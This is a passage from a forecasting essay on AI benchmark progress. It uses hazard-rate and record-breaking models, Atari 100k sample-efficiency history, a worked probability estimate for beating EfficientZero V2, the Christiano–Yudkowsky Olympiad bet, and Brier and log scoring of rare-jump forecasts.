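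*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25 for AI software in general, based on work by Erdil and colleagues. At that value, research must increase by 74% with each doubling of efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that such estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on more computation.

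### Speed and smoothness

The speed of progress seems to depend more on changes in research attention than on its level. When capable researchers first turn to a metric that others have ignored, a forecaster should expect faster progress than the old trend implies, especially if nobody has tuned existing methods for it. On a metric that has been heavily studied for years, the same number of researchers will probably make slower progress over time. Extra papers alone are weak evidence of a speedup. Dorner found more results on continuous control in 2019 than in earlier years, but no faster progress.

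Attention is a weaker guide to how smooth progress will be. It makes progress smoother if researchers can divide the largest advances among themselves, but a count of papers or authors doesn't show whether they can. Stockfish's strength jumped despite years of organized testing because adding the neural network was one large change. In the example with rare large finds, researchers who could split every advance would cut the chance of a year with a 4x gain by a factor of 200, but if they could split only the small ones, the chance would fall by about 10%. There is no direct evidence that the largest advances in reinforcement learning can be split, so a forecaster should lower the chance of a jump only modestly in a crowded field.

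## What the time since the last advance tells a forecaster

By October 2026, almost five years had passed since EfficientZero, and the best median score on Atari 100k had barely moved. A forecaster could conclude that the next advance is overdue, that the easy gains are gone, or that the wait means nothing. Each conclusion rests on a different assumption about where advances come from:

| Hypothesis | Chance of an advance in the next year, after a long wait | Size of the next gain |
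|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | the same as ever | the same as ever |
| Depletion | lower | smaller |
| Accumulation | the same or higher | larger |

### Three ways to read a long wait

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If it has a constant value λ per year, then:

P(no advance within t years) = e^(−λt)

If a forecaster knows λ, the time since the last advance doesn't help predict the next one. At λ = 0.5 per year, the chance of an advance in the next year is 39%, whether the last one came a week ago or ten years ago.

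Mathematical conjectures come close to this pattern. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* plots the share of conjectures listed on Wikipedia that were still open after a given time, and an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits it closely. On that curve, a 200-year-old conjecture has the same 6% chance of being resolved in the next decade as a new one. The data have biases, though. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and very hard conjectures may become famous for being hard.

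Under depletion, a field has a limited stock of improvements. Suppose there are six, and researchers find each remaining one at a rate of 0.3 a year. The hazard starts at 1.8 a year, so the first advance takes about seven months on average. After five have been found, the hazard is 0.3 a year, and the last one takes 40 months on average. If researchers find the biggest improvements first, the gains also shrink. The hazard in this example falls only when somebody finds an improvement. But the forecaster doesn't know how many are left, and a long wait suggests that there are few.

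Under accumulation, researchers keep producing useful ideas that nobody applies to the benchmark, until one team applies them together. If the unused ideas are worth u doublings of sample efficiency a year, the gain after a wait of w years is:

gain factor = 2^(u × w)

At one doubling a year, the eventual gain would be 2x after one year and 16x after four. Unused results do accumulate. Scientific American reports that language models have solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős by combining existing theorems. But these were niche problems, so they aren't evidence that the eventual gain is large.

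If ideas accumulate at the old trend rate, a 16x gain after four years only brings the field back to the trend, so it isn't a jump. If advances instead have the same chance of arriving each year and produce gains of a fixed size, a long wait makes a jump less likely, because the gain needed to exceed the trend keeps growing.

### Records thin out with attempts

Records become rarer even if nothing is running out. Suppose researchers make a series of independent attempts of equal quality, meaning that each attempt draws its score from the same distribution. Any of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the nth has a probability of 1/n of setting a record, whatever the distribution looks like. The expected number of records in n attempts is therefore:

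1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The expected number of records is 2.9 after 10 attempts and 5.2 after 100, so the last 90 attempts add only 2.3 on average. The chance that no attempt after attempt n, up to and including attempt m, sets a record is n/m. After 20 attempts, there is an even chance that none of the next 20 will set a record. Those 20 might take one year in a busy field and ten years in a quiet one.

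Krug's *Records in a changing world* describes two properties of this model that matter for forecasting. Records are independent of each other, so once a forecaster knows how many attempts there have been, the time since the last record adds no information. The expected wait for the next record is infinite, because the probability of a long wait falls too slowly as the wait gets longer, so a forecaster should use the median wait instead.

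More attempts each year can keep records coming. If the number of attempts grows by a factor of a each year, the yearly chance of a record settles at (a − 1)/a, which is 50% if attempts double every year. Yang devised this version to explain why Olympic records fall so often, and estimated that the population of athletes grew by about 8% between Games. That gives only a 7% chance of a record at each Games. *On the records* (2017) reports that Yang concluded population growth wasn't the main reason. Records also keep coming at a steady rate if the attempts themselves steadily improve, which seems to describe both athletes and algorithms better.

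Early Atari 100k results fit the version in which attempts improve over time. Six of the seven agents from SimPLe to EfficientZero whose medians are listed above set a record, counting the first. If all seven attempts were of equal quality, we would expect 2.6 records on average, and six or more in only about one series in 230. The list probably leaves out some failed attempts, which would make records look more frequent, but researchers were also building on each other's work.

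None of the next four agents with listed medians set a record. If every attempt is equally likely to be the best, the chance of no record in four attempts after the first seven is 7/11, or 64%. Even with 30 attempts in total, the chance of no record after the seventh would be 23%. Measured in attempts, the lull is surprising only if the attempts kept improving as they had before 2021.

### Updating an unknown rate

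In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the hazard rate from the same record that contains the lull. The standard method assumes that advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate and describes the forecaster's uncertainty about that rate with a gamma distribution. It has two parameters, a shape a and an exposure b, and its mean is a/b advances a year. Each observed advance adds 1 to a, and each year of observation adds 1 to b. The forecast is then:

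P(no advance within t years) = (b / (b + t))^a

Suppose a field has had three advances in 2.5 years. A common choice of prior adds half an advance to the count, so the shape is 3.5 and the exposure is 2.5 years. The estimated rate is 1.4 a year, and the chance of an advance in the next year is:

1 − (2.5 / 3.5)^3.5 = 69%

If five years then pass without an advance, the shape stays at 3.5 but the exposure rises to 7.5 years:

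1 − (7.5 / 8.5)^3.5 = 35%

The forecast halves because the forecaster's estimate of the rate has changed, even though the model assumes that the true rate stays constant. A wait is informative to anyone who doesn't already know the rate, so a falling forecast isn't by itself evidence of depletion.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, recommend a close relative of this formula. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S successes in T trials, but a stretch of time has no natural number of trials. After a decade without an earthquake, the rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if the decade is one trial, and 52% if each year is a trial. Their version works in continuous time, so the answer doesn't depend on the unit. For S successes in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is:

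(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

This is the gamma formula with one extra success instead of half of one. In the example, it gives 74% before the lull and 39% after it. They also warn against counting the first success if the observation period starts with it, because such a period always contains at least one. For Atari 100k, that means leaving out SimPLe. The extra success makes the rule's estimate too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait and little data to correct the estimate.

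The lull also provides a check on the model. Before it began, the model gave a probability of (2.5/7.5)^3.5, or 2%, to five years without an advance. A forecaster who sees something this unlikely should doubt that the rate is constant, as well as lower the estimate of it.

On Atari 100k the mismatch is worse. Five agents raised the median in the 32 months after SimPLe. With the same half-advance prior, the chance of no further record in the next 59 months, to October 2026, is about 0.3%. If EfficientZero V2 did raise the median in March 2024, the gap before it was 28 months, and the chance of a gap that long is about 3%. A constant yearly rate therefore describes the median poorly, although both figures exaggerate the case against it because they split the history where the lull began, a point nobody would have chosen in advance. The evidence against a constant rate is also weaker for the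 mean, which BBF raised after 18 months.

### Speedruns and machine learning benchmarks

One benchmark provides too little data to show how the size of gains changes over time, so Erdil and Sevilla (2023) pooled many in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. They started with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its records are plentiful and well documented. They used 1,731 records in 25 categories, then applied the same approach to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, with data up to November 2021.

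Their model predicts the size of an improvement from its place in the sequence:

log(size of improvement t) = α + β × log(t) + noise

Here t is 1 for the first improvement, 2 for the second, and so on. For speedruns, size means the drop in the logarithm of the record time. For benchmarks, it means the drop in the log-odds of an error, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the error rate. Each series has its own α, drawn from a shared distribution, so data from the other series help estimate α for a benchmark with three improvements.

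For machine learning, β was about −0.57. Each time the number of improvements doubles, the typical improvement becomes about a third smaller, and the tenth is about a quarter the size of the first. For speedruns, β was −0.93, so a doubling nearly halves the size. When β is below −1, the improvements add up to a finite total and the record approaches a limit, whereas above −1 they add up without bound. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that the machine learning benchmarks were far from saturated. Depletion there is mild, since gains shrink with every record but don't run out.

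In a test on 254 benchmarks, the model predicted the size of each benchmark's last improvement, which had been hidden from it. On a measure that penalizes large misses heavily, its average error was 16.93%, compared with 24.04% for a baseline that predicted no change. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, so it remains unclear how gains decline.

The baseline, which predicts no change, is easy to beat because every hidden result was known to be an improvement. In the harder speedrunning test, Erdil and Sevilla also simulated when records would be broken and predicted the record eight weeks ahead. Their error was 3.17%, against 3.99% for predicting no change. They did not forecast the dates of improvements in machine learning.

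Improvements varied widely around the trend. The top of a 95% range for the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla therefore consider sudden large improvements rare but possible. They estimate that about one record in 50 will be an improvement ten times the size of recent ones, which is not the same as a tenfold gain in sample efficiency.

On a logarithmic scale, EfficientZero's rise in the median was four to five times as large as a typical earlier rise. If the noise were as large as in Erdil and Sevilla's benchmarks, a step of that size would occur about once in 10 records if steps didn't shrink, and about once in 20 if they shrank at the estimated rate. The comparison is loose because their data include only metrics that run from 0 to 100%, and Atari scores aren't limited to that range. But the result agrees fairly well with a base rate of one jump in 10 records.

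Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records in both datasets were either constant or growing slowly, which is evidence against the simplest model. In that model, attempts are equal and come at a steady pace, so both the total time elapsed and the gaps should grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each new record.

The economist Charles Jones has proposed an explanation that resembles accumulation. Researchers can combine N ingredients in 2^N ways, so each new ingredient doubles the number of possible attempts. That growth is fast enough to keep the gaps constant. Erdil and Sevilla are not persuaded, because anyone free to choose both the pace of attempts and the distribution of their quality can fit a model to any series of records.

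### What followed three waits in Atari research

In 2016, sample efficiency on Atari barely improved. Dueling DQN had appeared in late 2015, and C51, the first agent to learn a distribution of rewards, came more than a year and a half later. According to Dorner, even C51 was only marginally better. Other researchers then quickly refined the approach and combined it with other methods, most famously in Rainbow.

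Under accumulation, a long wait should end in a large gain, but this one ended in a small gain. Depletion explains the wait better, since Dorner suspects that researchers had found most of the easy improvements in 2015. But a forecaster who expected the depletion of 2016 to continue would have missed the run of gains that followed. The new distributional approach seems to have raised the hazard rate by opening up a new stock of improvements. That stock didn't last long either, because the approach had lost most of its importance by the second half of 2018.

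Erdil and Sevilla saw similar breaks in a few of their speedrunning series, where slow progress suddenly became fast, but they had too few examples to model these breaks. C51 shows that a new kind of method can be a better sign of coming gains than the length of the lull, even if the method's first result barely beats the record.

EfficientZero is the best evidence for accumulation, because Ye and colleagues combined two methods that had both been public for 16 months. However, the resulting rise in the median only matched the earlier pace.

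A more recent combination took longer and gained less. In 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined BBF, from 2023, with MeanQ, a 2022 method that averages the estimates of several networks. They describe the two as largely complementary, and gave each of their five networks its own store of experience to keep their errors independent. The IQM still rose by only 14%, and the new agent beat BBF in 15 of 26 games.

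Two combinations can't establish a rule, but they show why the time since the last advance is a poor measure of how much can be gained from unused ideas, because the gain depends on how well those ideas work together. A forecaster can list untried combinations and ask researchers what they expect from each. For example, Feigenbaum and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would also help agents that learn a model of the game.

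### How a flat stretch distorts the next jump

A lull changes the yardstick for the advance that ends it. Suppose sample efficiency doubles every 12 months for three years, then stays flat for three years, and then rises 4x. The size of the jump depends on how the forecaster treats the flat years:

| Earlier trend | Time subtracted | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|
| First three years only | 36 months since the last record | 12 months behind |
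| All six years | 36 months since the last record | 12 months ahead |
| All six years | 1 month since the last paper, which set no record | 47 months ahead |

Including the flat years halves the earlier rate, so the same 4x gain counts as 48 months of progress instead of 24. Subtracting only the time since the latest paper then leaves most of the wait unsubtracted. These choices make long lulls appear to end in large jumps even if every gain is the same size. This alone could produce the pattern in AI Impacts' data, where the longest delays often came before the largest jumps.

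In Dorner's results for the C51 level, a 4x gain could equal anywhere from two months to seven years of progress, depending on how he counted the long flat stretch.

The safest approach is to report the jump calculated both with and without the flat years, always subtracting the full time since the last record. On Atari 100k, this choice will largely determine the result. At Dorner's doubling times of 10 to 18 months, an agent in October 2026 would need to be 10 to 60 times as sample-efficient as EfficientZero just to match the old trend. Measured against the nearly flat years since 2021, a 2x gain could look like a historic jump.

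### Hard benchmarks and abandoned ones

A record also stays flat when researchers stop trying to beat it. This looks the same on a chart of records as a benchmark that has become hard, but the two cases call for different forecasts. A forecaster can account for this by measuring exposure in attempts instead of years, using whatever counts of research attention are available.

In the earlier example, three advances in 2.5 years preceded five empty years. Suppose researchers made as many attempts per year during the lull as before it, or only a fifth as many. The chance of an advance in the next year then depends on how many they make from now on:

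| Attempts during the lull | Next year at the original level of attention | Next year at a fifth of that level |
|---|---|---|
| As many as before | 35% | 9% |
| A fifth as many | 59% | 18% |

If the benchmark was abandoned, an advance is less likely than the calendar-based 35% if researchers stay away, and much more likely if they return. A new prize or a large laboratory's interest should therefore move the forecast more on an abandoned benchmark than on one where many people have recently failed.

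Atari 100k is still in use. Peng and colleagues, *NASDAQ*, Chen and colleagues and Feigenbaum and colleagues all reported results on it in 2026, but none compared their agents with EfficientZero V2. Counting all these papers as attempts on the overall record would overstate how hard it is to beat, but it would also be wrong to count none, since any of these agents could have beaten it without aiming to. A forecaster has to give such papers partial weight, and the choice of weight can matter as much as the number of years since EfficientZero.

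## Turning the evidence into a probability

A forecaster who has a range of doubling times, a base rate for jumps and a count of quiet years still has to decide how much each one matters. This takes six steps:

1. Write a question that a stranger could settle on a fixed date.
2. Convert several plausible doubling times into expected gains, put a spread around each, and weight them.
3. Add a separate chance of a jump.
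4. Adjust for research attention and for elapsed time, once each.
5. Check whether a floor or ceiling blocks the predicted gain.
6. Vary each judgment to see how far the answer moves, and write down in advance what would change it.

For example, a forecaster in December 2026 might estimate the probability that a paper published by the end of 2028 will match EfficientZero V2's Atari 100k score with a quarter of the samples. That leaves 24 months for such a paper to appear.

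### A question that can be settled

Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286 for EfficientZero V2. In their table, the original EfficientZero has a mean of 1.945 and a median of 1.090, and BBF has a mean of 2.247 and a median of 0.917. V2 therefore holds the records for both mean and median, by modest margins.

"Match V2's score" is still ambiguous. The mean depends heavily on a few games, since Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix and Krull make up 58% of V2's total. The median is a better target, but normalizing the game scores in the same table gives a median of 1.23 and a mean of 2.68, which differ from the printed summary figures. An agent with a median of 1.25 would match V2 by one calculation and miss by the other. The question should therefore quote a number:

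*By December 31, 2028, will a public paper report an agent with a median human-normalized score of at least 1.286 on the 26 Atari 100k games after at most 25,000 steps (100,000 frames) per game?*

It also needs some rules:

- The agent starts each game with random weights and uses no outside data. Computation and practice inside a learned model are unlimited.
- The same settings apply to every game, and the score is the average of at least three runs at the end of training.
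- The random and human reference scores are those in Wang and colleagues' table.
- Learning curves count if they show the score at 25,000 steps for all 26 games.
- A named person settles disputes.

Most authors report scores only at 100,000 steps, so without the rule on learning curves, the answer could be no even if an agent were good enough.

### From doubling times to a first estimate

Using a quarter of the samples is a 4x gain in sample efficiency, or two doublings. Dorner's Atari doubling times of 10 and 18 months imply expected gains of 5.3x and 2.5x over 24 months. If progress has slowed to one doubling every 36 months, the expected gain is 1.6x.

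If progress followed the trend exactly, the answer would be yes at the fastest rate and no at the other two. But actual progress will scatter around any trend. Suppose the scatter over two years follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75 doublings. That figure is a judgment. It is lower than the two-year figure of about 1.15 implied by the earlier example with five finds a year, because that example includes the occasional large find, which is counted here in the jump component.

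At a doubling time of 18 months, the expected progress is 1.33 doublings. The target is 0.67 doublings higher, or 0.89 standard deviations, so the chance of reaching it is 19%. The same calculation for all three rates gives:

| Doubling time | Expected gain | Chance of at least 4x | Weight (judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 5.3x | 70% | 5% |
| 18 months | 2.5x | 19% | 20% |
| 36 months | 1.6x | 4% | 75% |

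The weights favor the slow rate, a doubling every 36 months, because progress since 2021 appears to have been even slower. EfficientZero V2's median score is 1.18 times the original's, and its mean score is 1.25 times. That implies a doubling time of 44 to 117 months, depending on whether a forecaster uses the median or the mean and on whether scores grow in proportion to samples or to their square root. The faster rates still deserve some weight, because scores can understate gains in sample efficiency and because Atari research recovered quickly from its lull in 2016.

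The weighted average is 10%.

The forecast period starts in December 2026 rather than March 2024, when V2 appeared, because the 33 months in between passed without any published agent that appears to beat V2. Including those months would lengthen the period to 57 months and give an expected gain of 3x even at the slow rate. The only argument for including them is that unused ideas have accumulated since V2, and the evidence for that is weak.

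### The chance of a jump

In the 61 months between EfficientZero's release and December 2026, one paper raised the record median and two raised the record mean. Adding half a record to each count, as before, gives an expected 0.6 to 1.0 records in the next 24 months. If about one record in ten is a jump as large as EfficientZero's, the chance of such a jump in those 24 months is roughly 8%.

Two adjustments come next:

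- **Attention.** None of the new Atari 100k agents from 2026 described earlier searches ahead, although V2 does. Few groups seem to be working on the kind of agent that holds the record, which slightly raises the chance that one of them finds something large. Moving from 8% to 10% seems enough, since the evidence that neglect leads to jumps is thin.
- **Elapsed time.** This needs no further adjustment, because the expected number of records already reflects the quiet years.

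If ordinary progress contributes 1.6x by 2028, a 2.5x jump is enough to reach the target. EfficientZero's gain over SPR was larger, roughly 3x to 8x, so the forecast treats any jump as sufficient.

The last component is the chance that someone publishes the result in a form that settles the question. Researchers with an agent this good would have a strong reason to advertise how little data it needs, but they might test it only at the standard budget. A reasonable guess is 80%. The forecast is then:

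P = R × (T + (1 − T) × J) = 0.80 × (0.103 + 0.897 × 0.10) = 15%

Here T is the chance that ordinary progress reaches the target, J is the chance of a jump and R is the chance that someone reports the result.

This calculation counts some progress twice. Dorner's doubling times already include the large jumps in the period he studied, so the jump component should arguably apply only to the slow rate. That would lower the forecast from 15% to 14%.

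### Is there a floor in the way?

A budget of 25,000 steps is about 28 minutes of play. That is enough for repeated attempts at most games, so the agent doesn't have to learn within a single episode. Maximum scores don't matter much, because V2 has already reached the target score. The agent also doesn't have to solve the hardest games. V2 scored 0 in Freeway and almost nothing in Private Eye, but beat the human in 15 games.

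Learning with a poor model is a more likely obstacle. Errors in V2's model affect its value estimates, especially early in training, so V2 relies on recorded rewards at first and continues to do so for its newest experience. An agent with a quarter of the data has less time to learn an accurate model before it has to use it. But Wang and colleagues found that V2's lead over other agents shrinks as data increases, which suggests that its methods help most when data is scarce.

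Neither point justifies a separate correction. They are further reasons to put most of the weight on the slow rate.

### How much the answer depends on each judgment

Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were:

| Assumption changed | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| All weight on a 36-month doubling time | 11% |
| All weight on 18 months | 22% |
| All weight on 10 months | 58% |
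| Equal weight on all three | 30% |
| No chance of a jump | 8% |
| 5% chance of a jump | 12% |
| 20% chance of a jump | 23% |
| Spread of 0.5 doublings | 12% |
| Spread of 1.15 doublings | 21% |
| 50% chance that someone reports the result | 10% |
| 100% chance that someone reports the result | 19% |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from the slowest rate to the fastest adds about five points to the forecast, while moving it to the middle rate adds only one. Each five-point increase in the chance of a jump adds nearly four points. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether the old pace could return and how common jumps are. Any forecast from 8% to 30% is defensible.

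The same model shows how to update the forecast as results appear. If there is no progress by the end of 2027, two doublings must happen in one year, and the forecast falls to about 4%. If a paper in mid-2027 reports matching V2's median with half the samples, only one doubling remains. That paper would also be evidence of faster progress, and moving the weights to 15%, 35% and 50% to reflect this gives a forecast of 38%.

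Forecasters can get some useful evidence now by training V2 for 25,000 steps, since Wang and colleagues released its code. If V2's score grows in proportion to samples, its median score at that point would be about 0.32, and a new agent would need to score four times as much. If it grows with the square root of samples, the median would be 0.64, and a new agent would need to score twice as much. If V2 scored 1.1, a small improvement could be enough, and the forecast should rise a lot.

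The number of attempts would rise if someone offered a prize for learning Atari games from little data, if a large laboratory decided to work on the problem, or if AI systems could run such experiments with little human help. In each case, the forecaster should estimate how many extra attempts to expect and raise the expected number of records accordingly.

### Common errors

Forecasters can easily count neglect twice because it can affect several parts of a forecast. A forecaster might double the chance of a jump because few groups work on agents that search, which alone would raise the forecast from 15% to 23%. They might also move 20 percentage points of weight from the slow rate to the fast one because they think progress stalled only when people stopped trying. That change alone would raise the forecast from 15% to 25%. Making both changes gives 31%, although both rest on the same fact.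 It is safer to write down each fact once, next to the number it changes.

Another error is to treat a retuned baseline as a discovery. *NASDAQ* includes an enhanced version of Rainbow that had a higher average score than SPR in games such as Assault, Breakout and Chopper Command, though most of these leads are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Still, if a new agent beats Rainbow's older published scores by a wide margin, much of its lead may come from improvements that could also have been made to Rainbow. The worked question avoids this problem by fixing a score and budget, which an agent can meet through either a new idea or better tuning. But the distinction matters for estimating how often new ideas produce jumps.

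Comparing scores from different evaluation protocols can create or hide a gain. Lu and colleagues warn that the published scores they list may come from protocols different from their own. They also had to make exceptions within their own tests. They started most of Simulus's games after a random number of idle moves, because otherwise the agent kept repeating the same playthrough, and they let agents choose actions partly at random in Breakout. Such details can matter when two agents differ by 10%, but they matter much less for a 4x gain in sample efficiency, provided both budgets use the same unit.

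The forecaster also has to decide which agents count before the result is known. Chen and colleagues, for example, didn't compare their agent with either version of EfficientZero. If the worked question asked only for "a new state of the art", a record among agents that don't search could settle it. If it asked only about agents that search, a breakthrough by an agent built on BBF wouldn't count. The wording above accepts any agent that learns from scratch.

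### What experts expected in 2016

Surveys provide a rare chance to check old forecasts about sample efficiency. A 2016 survey asked AI researchers when a program would outperform human novices on half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of play and with no game-specific knowledge. The median answer was five years, or about 2021. But when asked the question in a different way, they gave a 25% chance that it would take at least 20 years.

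EfficientZero appeared in November 2021, so the date looks impressive, but it is less clear whether EfficientZero met the goal. Twenty minutes of play is 18,000 steps, less than a fifth of its budget. Its median score at that point would have been about 0.20 if it had grown in proportion to the number of samples, or about 0.46 if it had grown with the square root of that number. These scores are fractions of what a professional game tester scored after two hours of practice. The survey asked about novices but didn't define them. A complete beginner might well score below 0.20 in many of the 26 Atari 100k games, in which case EfficientZero could have met the goal on that benchmark.

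But the survey didn't restrict the question to those games. On the usual set of 57, a program would have to win at least 29, including many of the games that the benchmark's designers left out because early agents learned nothing in them. Even after two hours, EfficientZero beat the tester in only 14 games and V2 in 15, so on a strict reading neither met the goal. On a loose reading, the median forecast may have been almost exactly right. We can't tell which reading is right because the survey didn't define "novice" or list the games.

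A yes on the worked question would nearly settle the matter for the 26 games, because an agent with a median of 1.286 after 28 minutes would beat the professional tester, let alone a novice, in at least half of them.

Dorner had a more precise expectation because he had fitted the trend the year before. When EfficientZero appeared, he wrote that the improvement was a bit more than he would have expected for the year but didn't seem extremely off-trend. His judgment is consistent with the estimates that put EfficientZero up to about a year ahead of trend, but it understates the jump if the larger estimates are right. Nobody can score his judgment as a forecast, because he made it after seeing the result and gave no probability.

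### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found an event to which they gave different probabilities. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives their forecasts of whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which his rules usually defined as problem 6.

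The wording caused trouble even though both men had thought about it. Yudkowsky had said the capability would have to exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before the contest it entered. On a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued in early 2025 over whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano ruled that out. If an AI had first reached gold level in the autumn of 2025, the answer would have been yes under Yudkowsky's definition and no under Christiano's.

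In July 2025, the contest's graders gave an advanced version of Google's Gemini model 35 points out of 42, enough for gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). It solved five problems within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, Google's systems had scored 28 points, enough only for silver, and had needed two to three days of computation. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, notes that OpenAI's model also scored 35 and that both models failed only on problem 6. Christiano confirmed that the gold-medal forecast had resolved as yes. His 4% forecast for the hardest problem was consistent with these two models' results.

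Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he had also thought an AI was unlikely to win gold. He gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favor, or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally would now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and would need more than three such results in total to reach 10 to 1.

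Even a ratio of 2 to 1 is probably too strong. One reader of the original post suggested about 1.05 to 1, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He had also written in advance that we would learn little from the bet about extrapolating trends, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate, or about smooth progress in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving. So we can't tell from the result whether neglect explains jumps like EfficientZero's.

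The score also depended on the choice of problems. Another reader, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, warned that a specialized program could earn 35 points on some exams without being close to solving the hardest problem. The 2025 models did score 35 without solving problem 6, although Google's model worked in ordinary language and was not a narrow equation solver.

Many other forecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier questions, put the probability of gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three tests of language models.

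But on the tournament's 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The tournament therefore doesn't show that bold forecasts are usually more accurate. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. For the worked question, this suggests asking several people for their own weights, using the median answer, and checking it against the plain trend.

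### How to score forecasts of rare jumps

The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasts of jumps have the same problem, since someone who always says "no jump" will look excellent for years. A fair test needs many questions and a score that rewards forecasters for giving the probabilities they actually believe.

Two scores are common. The Brier score is the squared error of the forecast:

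Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. In the Olympiad bet, Christiano had a Brier score of 0.85 and a log score of 3.6 bits, while Yudkowsky had a Brier score of 0.71 and a log score of 2.6 bits.

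Suppose that one benchmark in ten really does have a jump during the period, and that each forecaster gives the same probability every time. These are their expected average scores:

| Probability given to each jump | Brier score | Log score, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.093 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.47 |
| 15% | 0.093 | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.130 | 0.64 |

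Both scores are best on average when the forecast is the true rate of 10%, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. But the Brier score is only slightly worse for a forecast of 1%, which understates the rate of jumps tenfold. The log score separates the two forecasts more clearly. The expected difference between them is twice its standard error after about 100 questions with the log score, compared with about 180 with the Brier score.

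The log score has a drawback too. One confident mistake can outweigh all the other forecasts, and a forecast of 0% for an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, which later forecasts can't offset. Forecasters who use the log score should agree on a minimum probability, such as 1%, and report both scores.

The list of benchmarks has to be final before the period starts, and every benchmark on it has to count toward the score. If a record rises by 5%, or nobody publishes anything, the outcome is "no jump" and counts as much as a jump would. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano likewise wanted to consider surprising results alongside all the cases in which researchers made only modest progress.

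A yes-or-no forecast of a jump, however, discards most of the information in the size of the gain. It is better to assign a probability to each of several ranges, such as no gain, up to 1.5x, 1.5x to 4x, and more than 4x, and apply the log score to the range that occurs. Forecasters can then learn about the trend from small gains, even in years without a jump.

Benchmarks are also not independent tests, because a single new method can raise the record on many of them at once, just as one event caused jumps in several of AI Impacts' trends. Forecasters should group benchmarks that the same method is likely to improve, and treat each group as closer to one question than to many. Ten groups followed for ten years would come closer to the required number than a hundred Atari variants scored in a single year.
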